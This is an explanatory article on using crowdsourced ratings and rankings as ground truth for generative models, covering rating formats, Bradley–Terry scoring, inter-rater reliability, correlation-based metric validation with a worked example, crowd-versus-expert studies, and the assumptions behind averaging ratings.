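# Crowdsourced Ratings and Rankings as Ground Truth for Generative Models, and the Limits of Validating Metrics by Correlation

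## How do people score generative models, and how are automatic metrics checked against them?

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called a prompt. ChatGPT, for example, writes text, and Stable Diffusion makes images. People who build or study these models score them to find out which of two is better or whether a change has helped. They can ask people to judge the outputs, or they can use an automatic metric, a program that scores outputs without a human. Metrics are cheap and fast, but researchers need to check that the scores reflect the quality of the outputs, usually by comparing them with human judgments. Those judgments then serve as the ground truth, which is the set of answers that researchers treat as correct when they score a model or a metric.

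### Why a generated output has no answer key

A program that names the animal in a photograph is easy to score because someone can write down the right answer beforehand. But many different pictures would satisfy the prompt "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", and the same goes for summaries, stories and most chatbot replies. In translation and summarisation, researchers have long relied on reference answers, a few good outputs that people wrote in advance and that a program compares with the model's output. This works tolerably where good answers resemble each other, but in open-ended writing they often don't. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, point out that a handful of references cannot cover the space of possible outputs, so a good text may score poorly only because it differs from them.

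Qualities such as coherence and faithfulness are also hard to define, and no instrument measures them directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare evaluating them to measuring democracy or ideology in the social sciences, because abstract concepts like these have no "directly observable, universally agreed-upon labels" to check a measurement against. They add that a set of labels can be in common use without anyone having validated it.

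### From prompt to published score

To have people score generative models, researchers pick a set of prompts, run every model on each prompt and show the outputs to raters. The raters are often crowd workers, who sign up on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific to do small paid judging tasks, usually without special training.

A rating is a score for one output on a fixed scale. For example, *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) asked raters "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" and gave them five grades and an "Unsure" button to choose from. A ranking orders several outputs from best to worst, and a ranking of only two outputs is a pairwise comparison. Both are closed-form tasks, in which the rater can only choose among answers the researcher fixed in advance. In an open-ended task, the rater produces the answer, such as a correction, a marked error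 or a comment.

Each format has drawbacks. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 papers on image generation and found human evaluations in 20. Ten asked raters to pick the best of two or more images, nine asked for a ranking and three used a rating scale. Comparing images is easier than rating them, and raters tend to do it more consistently. But an image can win because the alternative was bad, and results from different years are hard to compare once the older baselines are outdated. For these reasons, Otani and colleagues chose ratings for their own protocol, while accepting that ratings are noisier.

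*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) used crowd workers to score five generation methods, each running on three underlying models. Each method generated one image per model for each of 553 prompts, for a total of 8,295 images. For each image, three Prolific workers judged whether it matched its prompt, giving 24,885 judgments. An image passed if at least two of the three said it matched, and a method's score on a given model was the share of its images that passed. Workers judged about 100 images in a session of about 25 minutes, or about 15 seconds per image.

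At that speed some workers will click without looking, so researchers filter them. *NAMESAKES*, a study of whether image models have memorised people's faces, included a pair of real photographs of the same person in its 2026 survey and excluded anyone who scored the pair below 4 out of 5. This removed two of 38 batches of work. *TIQA* (2026), a study of the quality of lettering in generated images, required workers to score at least eight out of ten on an entrance exam and hid control questions among the real ones.

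The filter used to select raters can change the results substantially. Otani and colleagues ran one rating task under several filters, using 100 images from Stable Diffusion and 100 real photographs. Adults from anywhere in the world with a long record of approved work rated the realism of the generated images 3.81 out of 5. Workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" status, which the site grants for good performance, rated it 2.65. The gap between generated and real images doubled, from about one point to about two. The first group also spent half as long on each task.

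Researchers then merge the ratings for each item into a single answer, called the gold label, by averaging them or taking the majority. Otani and colleagues averaged the ratings for each image and then averaged the image scores for each model. *TIQA* collected 50 ratings per image and used a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme ratings at both ends before averaging. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of world knowledge in image models, accepted unanimous scores directly, merged scores one point apart by a fixed rule, and had a review procedure for discrepancies. Its three raters could not see each other's scores, but they could see evidence from the benchmark's judge, which may have influenced their ratings. Whatever the rule, a gold label hides annotator variance, the spread in different raters' answers for the same output.

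Crowdsourced annotation is cheap. For one dataset, Otani and colleagues collected 15,000 annotations from 148 workers in 30 hours, at five cents per annotation, or $750 in wages.

Pairwise comparisons need a different kind of merging, because they yield wins and losses and no scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns comparisons into one strength score per model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. If model i has score sᵢ and model j has score sⱼ, then

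P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of sᵢ − sⱼ. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A statistician can fit the model by finding the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. When researchers rank language models this way, each comparison records which of two models' replies to the same prompt a person preferred.

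### Reliability and validity

When raters agree on nearly everything, their judgments are reliable, meaning consistent on repetition, but they may not be valid, meaning that they measure what the researcher intended. For example, raters asked to grade how well an image matches its prompt might all mark down ugly images. Their agreement would be excellent, but their scores would partly measure beauty. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the quality it is named after, rather than something correlated with it.

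Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, take the distinction between random and systematic error from educational testing, where an observed score is a true score plus error. Random error fluctuates around zero and averages out over many measurements, but it lowers reliability. Systematic error persistently pushes scores away from the truth, which reduces validity. Hiring more raters of the same kind helps with random error but not with an error they all share.

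Reliability is the easier property to measure. *Progressive Seed Pruning* reports that all raters gave the same answer on 80.3% of images. But raw agreement can overstate reliability: on a yes-or-no question, three raters who each said yes at random 90% of the time, without looking, would be unanimous on 73% of images. Two common statistics, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, therefore correct for chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Otani and colleagues used alpha to test the wording of their questions. With generic labels on the five-point scale, alpha was 0.18 for realism and 0.07 for match with the prompt. More specific questions and labels raised these to 0.39 and 0.26, much higher but still low.

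### The kinds of automatic metric

Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Embedding metrics turn texts or images into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure how close two lists are. BERTScore compares two texts this way, and CLIPScore compares an image with its prompt. Question-answering metrics generate questions about what the output should contain and check whether another model can answer them correctly from the output. Learned scorers are neural networks trained to imitate human judgments, often on past ratings. Language-model judges are general chatbots instructed to grade an output or choose between two.

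### Validating a metric, with a worked example

Metric validation tests whether a metric can be trusted. Researchers usually collect human ratings, or gold labels, for a set of outputs, run the metric on the same outputs, and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. Correlation ranges from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the scores move together. In Xiao and colleagues' terms, this tests concurrent validity, which is agreement with a reference measure that has itself been validated. The human ratings are used as that reference whether or not anyone has validated them.

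The table below shows invented data for five models and two prompts. The ratings are averages on a 1-to-5 scale, and the metric runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Rating, prompt 1 | Metric, prompt 1 | Rating, prompt 2 | Metric, prompt 2 | Mean rating | Mean metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 70 | 4.0 | 90 | 4.5 | 80 |
| B | 3.5 | 95 | 4.5 | 85 | 4.0 | 90 |
| C | 2.5 | 80 | 3.5 | 40 | 3.0 | 60 |
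| D | 3.0 | 60 | 2.0 | 80 | 2.5 | 70 |
| E | 1.0 | 55 | 1.0 | 45 | 1.0 | 50 |

Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how close the points given by the last two columns lie to a straight line. The average rating is 3 and the average metric score is 70. For each model, the calculation multiplies the rating's difference from its average by the metric score's difference from its average. Model A is 1.5 above the average rating and 10 above the average metric score, which gives 15. The five products sum to 75. Squaring the differences and adding them up gives 7.5 for the ratings and 1,000 for the metric. The square root of 7.5 × 1,000 is 86.6, so r = 75 / 86.6 = 0.87.

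Spearman's coefficient, ρ, uses only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. The raters' order is A, B, C, D, E, and the metric's is B, A, D, C, E. Four models differ by one place, so the squared differences in rank sum to 4. With five models and no ties, ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.80.

Kendall's coefficient, τ, compares the metric's ranking with the raters' ranking one pair of models at a time. Five models make ten pairs. The metric puts eight of them in the same order as the raters and two in the opposite order (A with B, C with D), so τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60. A τ of 0.60 therefore means that the metric agrees with the raters on 80% of the pairs. Some variants allow for ties.

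The same ten numbers gave a Pearson of 0.87, a Spearman of 0.80 and a Kendall of 0.60, so one paper's Pearson can't be meaningfully compared with another's Kendall. A metric that ranks every model correctly but isn't linearly related to the human scores gets a Spearman and Kendall of 1 but a lower Pearson. Swapping two adjacent models lowers Kendall by 0.2 in this table, however close their scores are. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives this heavy penalty for swapping nearly tied systems as the reason WMT, a machine translation competition with a track for metrics, switched to Pearson in 2014 for comparing whole systems.

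The correlations so far were system-level, meaning they measured agreement on the average scores of whole models. The invented metric does much worse on instance-level correlation, which measures agreement on individual outputs. Within each prompt it orders seven of the ten pairs correctly, so Kendall falls to 0.40. Pearson over all ten outputs pooled is 0.44, about half the earlier figure. Errors on individual outputs can cancel in a model's average, as they do for Model C, where the metric scores the first output far too high and the second far too low. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes the same pattern in published research, where metrics tend to do better on systems than on sentences. A metric like the invented one might be good enough for choosing between models, but it would be a poor tool for picking the best of several outputs or finding the failures.

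Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, list three meanings of "instance level": pool all outputs, as with the 0.44; correlate the models within each prompt and average over the prompts, as with the 0.40; or correlate the prompts within each model and average over the models. Adding the system level makes four options, and each can use any of the three coefficients, for twelve measures in total. They tried all twelve on a standard set of rated summaries, and no two gave the same ranking of metrics. They also report that some researchers do not clearly state which measure they used.

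Unreliable ratings also limit how strongly a metric can correlate with them. Xiao and colleagues cite a classical theorem that the correlation between two scores cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of variance that is not random error. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.64, even a metric with no random error cannot correlate with them above 0.80, except by chance in a small sample. A moderate correlation may therefore reflect a poor metric, noisy ratings or both.

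### Published validations

Researchers still routinely use this procedure to justify new metrics, despite its known faults. A typical example is *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which uses question answering to measure how faithful an image is to its prompt. The language model GPT-3 breaks each prompt into elements and writes questions about them, such as "Is the dog wet or dry?". A second language model removes questions with doubtful answers. A third model, which can process images, answers the remaining questions about the image, and the score is the share of correct answers.

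The validation of TIFA used 800 images, which five image models generated from 160 prompts each. Two raters scored each image from 1 to 5 on "Does the image match the text?", and the average of their scores was its gold label. The raters were 20 graduate students rather than a paid crowd, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.67. The best version of TIFA reached a Spearman correlation of 0.60 and a Kendall correlation of 0.47 with these labels, compared with 0.33 and 0.23 for CLIPScore, the popular metric at the time.

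The guidelines given to raters probably contributed to this large margin. They told raters to count the elements of the prompt that were missing or wrong in the image and to base the score on that count. For instance, an image missing more than half the elements got a 2. TIFA also breaks the prompt into elements and checks each one, so its definition of faithfulness was nearly the same as the raters', while CLIPScore's was not. The definition is sensible, but the 0.60 shows that TIFA can automate this way of counting. Raters given the question without the guidelines might have agreed with TIFA less.

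The practice has changed little since. *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether image models can work out what a prompt implies, for example that in a swimming pool a beach ball floats and a marble sinks. One language model writes questions and marking criteria for each prompt, and a second model that takes images as input marks the results. The team validated the scores on 640 images from eight models. Three volunteer postgraduates rated each image, and the paper calls the average a "gold-standard" human score. The team tried twelve pairings of question-writer and marker. The best on average, GPT-5.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 and a Kendall correlation of 0.59 with the human scores. CLIPScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.45, and the newer VQAScore 0.58.

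Sun and colleagues used the same human scores to choose the best of twelve pairings and to evaluate it, which tends to inflate its result. This bias can't explain the pairing's lead over the older metrics, since even the weakest of the twelve averaged 0.63.

Researchers working on text also reuse old ratings. *DiffScore* (2026), which introduces a new text metric, reports correlations at both levels, and one of its tests uses translations from the 2019 round of WMT. On single sentences in that test, BLEU has an average Kendall correlation of 0.22 and BERTScore 0.34. By the pair-counting above, they put roughly 61% and 67% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing.

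Researchers validate language-model judges the same way. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) wanted to grade how well 20 language models fill gaps in stories, on five qualities such as fluency and coherence. Reading one completion in context took a rater eight minutes, so even a sample of 300 took each of the two raters 40 hours. The raters' agreement with each other had an average kappa of 0.65. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had average Spearman correlations of 0.60 with one rater and 0.56 with the other. Hossain and colleagues call the gap between these figures small and conclude that the judge is a reliable substitute for the raters, but kappa and Spearman are different statistics, so the difference between them means little. The judge then graded the models' completions, and its grades produced the benchmark's most striking result,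 that a model with 2 billion parameters scored 4.02 out of 5 and one with 70 billion only 3.71.

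## Do crowd workers judge quality as experts do?

Using crowd ratings as ground truth assumes that crowd workers would mostly agree with a careful expert. They often do on simple labels, once researchers combine a few answers per item. They do worse on long or polished text, because judging it takes close reading and some fact-checking.

### Simple labels

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, made the classic case for crowd workers. They had Mechanical Turk workers redo five closed-form language tasks that experts had already done, with ten workers answering each item. The workers scored headlines for emotions such as anger and joy, rated how similar two words were, decided whether one sentence followed from another, said which of two events came first, and chose the right meaning of "president" in a paragraph.

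A single worker was less reliable than a single expert. On the six emotions, one expert's scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with the other experts' scores, compared with 0.42 for one worker's. But the average of four workers matched one expert. Matching an expert took only two workers for anger, disgust and sadness, but nine for surprise, and even ten weren't enough for fear. All 7,000 headline scores cost $2. On the sentence pairs, a majority vote of ten workers gave the experts' answer 89.7% of the time, slightly below the 91% to 96% at which experts agreed with each other. On "president", the workers went against the expert label in only one of 177 examples, by nine votes to one, and the label turned out to be wrong.

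Snow and colleagues gained a little more accuracy by weighting the votes. They measured each worker's accuracy on items with known answers. In the simplest version, the vote of a worker with accuracy p is weighted by log(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.2 for a worker who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time and zero for one who guesses at random, so one 90% worker outweighs five 60% workers. A fuller version, which also models which way each worker tends to err, raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on the sentence pairs and 3.4% on the order of events.

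These tasks suit a crowd because the items are short and any fluent reader can answer most of them quickly. Different workers then tend to make different mistakes, which cancel out.

Newer results on labelling are less favourable to crowd workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowd workers each classified 20 texts from published research. They consistently agreed with human coders less than language models did. The test was hard for newcomers, since half of the texts were those on which language models disagreed most.

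### Stories

Rating a story takes more work than labelling a headline. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) used 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose stories often strayed from the prompt. Three crowd workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Three English teachers then did the same in the same interface.

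| Raters | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from running the same task on three different days with new workers each time. On the third day, the crowd rated human stories 3.46 for relevance and GPT-2's stories 3.44, whereas the teachers' ratings of the two differed by more than a point. A researcher who ran the crowd task only on that day would have concluded that GPT-2 stuck to the prompt as well as people did.

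Many workers can't have read the stories properly. Amazon's timer is misleading because workers open several tasks at once, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions instead. One worker averaged 360 seconds per story on Amazon's timer, but the median gap between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human-written stories and 87 on GPT-2's. When Karpinska and colleagues removed every worker with a median under 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average.

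The crowd's ratings improved a lot when workers saw the human and GPT-2 stories together. The gap between their ratings of the two was then about two thirds of the teachers' gap on coherence, relevance and likability. Carelessness therefore isn't the whole explanation, and Karpinska and colleagues suspect that workers who see only incoherent stories become generous in their ratings.

Some of the apparent benefit of the teachers' expertise probably comes from practice at the task. The same three teachers rated all 400 stories and said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, whereas most crowd workers rated only one or two.

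### Form and content

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 untrained Mechanical Turk workers to read five texts each and say whether a person or a machine wrote them. The texts were short stories, news articles and recipes. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, its 2020 successor, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

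This doesn't by itself show that the workers were poor judges of quality. If a machine writes as well as the average person, even a perfect judge of quality couldn't tell their writing apart. Clark and colleagues also didn't test experts. The workers' explanations are better evidence of how they judged. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, and others as a sign of a machine.

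Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training. The best, which gave workers three practice texts with the right answer and an explanation, doubled the share of their reasons that concerned content to 50%. But accuracy rose only to 55%, with no significant gain on stories, news or recipes separately. Attention to form is even less useful today, because current models make very few of the grammatical errors those workers were looking for.

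Factual errors are a clearer test, because a reader can look up the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make chatbots answer in a cautious or an assertive tone. Workers from Prolific, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each reply contained various errors. The researchers carefully marked a subset of the replies themselves, as a stand-in for experts.

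| Tone of the reply | Replies with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers ranked the three tones for accuracy in the reverse of the researchers' order. Assertive replies had the most errors, but workers reported only about one for every eleven the researchers did. For cautious replies, workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did. Cautious replies were more accurate, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers had designed the experiment, so they weren't neutral judges, but their bias would have to be very large to produce this pattern.

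The usual attention checks wouldn't have caught the problem. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of workers, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a reply to a different prompt. Workers rated it below the reply beside it more than 97% of the time, so they were reading. But they also marked these misplaced replies as less factual, although a reply's accuracy doesn't depend on the prompt it's shown with. Workers seem to have formed a general impression first and then marked errors to fit it.

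That earlier experiment also tested what goes into a preference score, the single overall grade that many evaluations collect. One group of workers graded 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by their own standards, while another group marked ten types of error. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the grade. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting what was in the prompt lowered it much less. Some of this difference may arise because crowd workers also marked the errors. If they missed most of the factual errors, the regression would underestimate how much such errors matter to people who notice them. Either way, a model could get a good overall grade while making many factual errors.

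### Professional translators and the 2020 contest

The largest comparison comes from machine translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-scored translations from the 2020 WMT competition. The ten English-to-German "systems" included three human translations, and the ten Chinese-to-English "systems" included two.

Raters in the contest had scored translations from 0 to 100. The English–German raters were researchers and translators, who saw the source text. The Chinese–English raters were crowd workers, who compared each translation with a human reference without seeing the Chinese source.

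Freitag and colleagues hired professional translators instead, six per language pair, and had three of them score each segment, which is usually a sentence. They used MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a method in which raters mark errors and a formula turns the marks into a score. The translators read each segment in the context of its document, highlighted every error (up to five), and gave each one a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The weights were:

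- 5 for a major error, which could mislead or confuse the reader
- 1 for a minor error, or 0.1 if it was only punctuation
- 0 for a neutral remark, such as a preference for another wording
- 25 for a "non-translation", a segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors

A segment with one major mistranslation, one minor grammar error and one minor punctuation error therefore scores 6.1, where lower is better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the systems well and gave a stable ranking when they resampled the data. So the weight doesn't measure how much readers mind a major error. The choice of weight matters less than it might, because counting only the major errors gives almost the same ranking.

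In a simpler test from the same study, crowd workers and a second group of professionals rated the same translations from 0 to 6. The table gives the results for six of the ten Chinese–English systems, with ranks in brackets.

| Translation | Contest rank | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not scored | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human B | 9 | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
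| VolcTrans | 1 | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 8 | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 4.91 (9) | 3.95 (9) | 5.48 (9) |
| Online-B | 5 | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

The contest ranked Human B last of the nine systems it scored, whereas the professionals ranked both human translations clearly above the other systems. Across all the systems, the contest's scores correlated negatively with MQM.

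The contest raters differed from the MQM raters in who they were, what they saw and how they scored. The 0-to-6 test helps separate these differences, because the crowd workers and professionals both saw the source text and used the same scale. Even without marking errors, the professionals ranked the human translations first, although marking may bring out other things that raters know. The crowd ranked a machine translation system first and Human B seventh. Some of the crowd's ordering may be noise, because its average scores spanned only 0.28 points and it gave one rating per segment, while the professionals gave three.

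The English–German contest used no crowd workers, but its raters still misjudged the human translations. Under MQM, where lower scores are better, the three human translations scored 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41, and the best machine translation scored 2.02. The contest had ranked the three human translations first, fourth and last, respectively. The last-ranked one was an existing translation that linguists had paraphrased as heavily as they could. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check against the source.

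Professional translators may favour the work of other professionals because they share habits of style, and this could account for part of the gap. But in English–German, mistranslations, which are more than a matter of taste, account for more than 60% of the difference between the machines and the two ordinary human translations.

The contest's scores were also the ground truth for its metrics track. When Freitag and colleagues replaced them with MQM scores, the ranking of metrics changed completely. The metrics' average system-level Pearson correlation with human scores rose from 0.54 to 0.88 in English–German and from 0.32 to 0.55 in Chinese–English. Most metrics agreed with the professionals' scores better than the contest's human scores did. A metric could therefore have scored poorly in 2020 because the contest's raters were wrong.

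Those figures cover only machine translations. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations, the metrics' average Kendall correlation with MQM in English–German fell from 0.64 to 0.12, because the metrics could rank the machine translations but didn't score the better human translations above them.

### Disagreement among experts

Experts are an imperfect standard too, because some score more strictly than others. In Freitag and colleagues' data, the strictest English–German translator gave error scores 23% above the average, and the most lenient gave scores 15% below it. For Chinese–English, the range was from 26% above to 29% below. These differences barely affect the rankings, because each translator scored all ten systems on the same documents, so a strict translator marked them all down. They would matter more if different translators had scored different systems.

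In Karpinska and colleagues' study, teachers agreed fairly well on the relevance of GPT-2's stories (an alpha of 0.54), poorly on their coherence (0.17) and not at all on their likability. Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 cases of strong disagreement, excluding likability. They first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories. Much of the disagreement had come from lapses, missing background knowledge or unclear rules, such as whether slang in a story counts as bad grammar. Crowd workers rarely get to resolve such problems through discussion.

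Likability is different because there may be no correct answer for an expert to know. To find out whether ordinary readers enjoy a story, researchers should ask ordinary readers. Snow and colleagues' headlines are a borderline case. The researchers treated the experts' scores as the truth, but how frightening a headline is depends at least partly on how readers react to it, so the crowd's poor result on fear may not have been a mistake. For questions like these, researchers should check that the raters, both paid workers and volunteers who vote on chatbots, resemble the intended audience.

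*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites work that found crowd workers unsuited to judging whether a text is useful or repetitive, but acceptable for judging other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully.

### Too few prompts and raters

Even good raters give unreliable rankings when there are too few raters or prompts. Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets from a large set of image ratings. With few prompts, the ranking of four image models often changed from one draw to the next. They say in one place that a stable ranking needs more than 100 prompts and in another that it needs more than 500, and many of the papers they reviewed had used fewer than 100. With few raters per image, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than real photographs at matching the caption, although the photographs scored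 higher on average. As a cautious rule, they suggest trusting only differences of more than half a point on the five-point scale.

Workers also agreed less when the prompts were harder. In Otani and colleagues' study, they agreed moderately on images for everyday captions, with an alpha of 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for match with the prompt. On deliberately awkward prompts, with rare words and misspellings, the alphas fell to 0.13 and 0.19.

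Readers of published papers usually can't check any of this. Of the 20 image-generation papers with human evaluations in Otani and colleagues' review, 18 reported the number of images, but only four reported the number of ratings per image. Only three said where their raters came from, and none reported how well raters agreed. Karpinska and colleagues found similar gaps in 45 papers on stories, puns and other open-ended text. Of those, 32 didn't report the qualifications they required of workers.

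### Screening and its cost

Stricter screening of workers made a large difference to Otani and colleagues' image ratings, but it helped less with stories. When Karpinska and colleagues required an approval rate of at least 99% over 10,000 past tasks, they still had to discard 35% of the ratings because workers had completed them too fast. Approval rates are a weak filter because researchers seldom reject work. By one estimate that Karpinska and colleagues cite, 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or higher. They recommend a language test, practice items, a cap on how many items one worker can rate, and a check on the actual time spent per item.

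Changing the task can also help. Hosking and colleagues found that workers who first checked a reply for specific errors gave overall grades that followed those errors more closely. This is useful if the researcher has chosen the right errors, but it also means the grade partly reflects the researcher's checklist.

Discarding bad work uses up much of the saving that makes crowds attractive. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 for crowd ratings of 200 stories and $187.50 for teachers' ratings. If 42% of the crowd ratings are unusable, the same number of usable ones costs about $248. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people and language models at telling singular "they" from plural "they", had to disregard 23 of 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100. The students were right 80.8% of the time, compared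 with 68.5% for crowd workers who called themselves experts in English, but there were too few students for the difference to be statistically significant.

Professional error marking also needs many ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking requires about 950 rated segments per system in English–German and 3,700 in Chinese–English, with one translator per segment. According to the MQM guidelines, the price is very roughly $1 per segment for three raters.

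### Crowd workers who answer with AI

Crowd workers can now use a chatbot to do the task for them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had, which suggests that less experienced researchers had missed some of these answers. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

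Researchers mostly spot AI-generated answers by their style or by how fast they arrive. Velutharambath and colleagues think such answers can't yet be detected reliably in crowdsourced text. The common precautions are warnings and attention checks, and some researchers disable copying and pasting. Warnings may backfire by giving workers the idea of using AI.

These figures all cover written answers, and it is unclear how many workers use AI to produce ratings. AI-generated ratings would be harder to detect, because a click on a five-point scale has no writing style and only its timing might look odd. Workers can easily paste a long reply into a chatbot and ask for a score, which may well be quicker than reading it. If researchers then validated a language-model judge against such ratings, they would partly be comparing one model with another, and the correlation could be high even if both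 models made the same mistakes.

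## Can many ratings and comparisons be combined into one score?

An average rating or a Bradley–Terry score usually ranks models sensibly when one is clearly better than the others. Both become unreliable when the models are close in quality, when one occasionally fails badly, or when raters want different things from an output.

### What an average assumes

Researchers who rank models by average rating rarely state the assumptions about raters that this method relies on. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) used economic theory to spell out these assumptions in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*.

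A model can produce many outputs for the same prompt, some more likely than others. Economists call a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities a lottery, so preferring one model to another means preferring one lottery to another. A rating is then the rater's estimate of an output's utility, or how good the rater finds it.

Averaging ratings makes sense only if the distances between the numbers are meaningful, not just their order. If a rater finds one story bad, one fair and one good, scores of 1, 2 and 3 express that order, and so do scores of 1, 2 and 10. A model that wrote the bad story and the good one would tie with a model that wrote two fair ones under the first set of scores, with both averaging 2, but would win by 5.5 to 2 under the second.

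John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when averages are legitimate. They proved that people choose the lottery with the highest average utility if their preferences obey four axioms:

- Completeness: they can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
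- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into X and Y, in equal proportion, doesn't change which they prefer.

If a rater obeys these axioms and reports utilities accurately, that rater prefers the model with the higher average rating. Averaging over several raters also requires their scales to have the same end points.

### Unequal steps and rounding

An average on a five-point scale treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but nobody can verify that raters see it that way. In a survey that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite, 31 of 38 papers with such scales assumed equal steps, and only one justified the assumption. A common correction, rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread, doesn't help because it multiplies all of a rater's steps by the same factor.

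Ratings can mislead even if the steps are equal, because raters have to round. Suppose a rater always rounds utilities up to the next whole number, and two models write two outputs each:

| Model | Utilities | Average utility | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.9 and 3.9 | 3.9 | 4 and 4 | 4.0 |
| Y | 3.1 and 4.1 | 3.6 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |

X is better on average, but Y gets the higher rating. Rounding adds an average of 0.1 to X's outputs and 0.9 to Y's, and this 0.8 advantage outweighs Y's true deficit of 0.3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that, in general, the order reverses whenever rounding favours the worse model, on average, by more than its deficit in utility. Rounding up adds less than one point to any output, so a reversal can only happen between models less than one point apart. Many published comparisons fall within this range, since new models are often small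 improvements on old ones.

Rounding to the nearest whole number works in this case but fails in others. Two outputs worth 3.4 each would both get a 3, while outputs worth 2.6 and 3.6 would get a 3 and a 4. The second pair would have the higher average rating, although its average utility is lower (3.1 versus 3.4).

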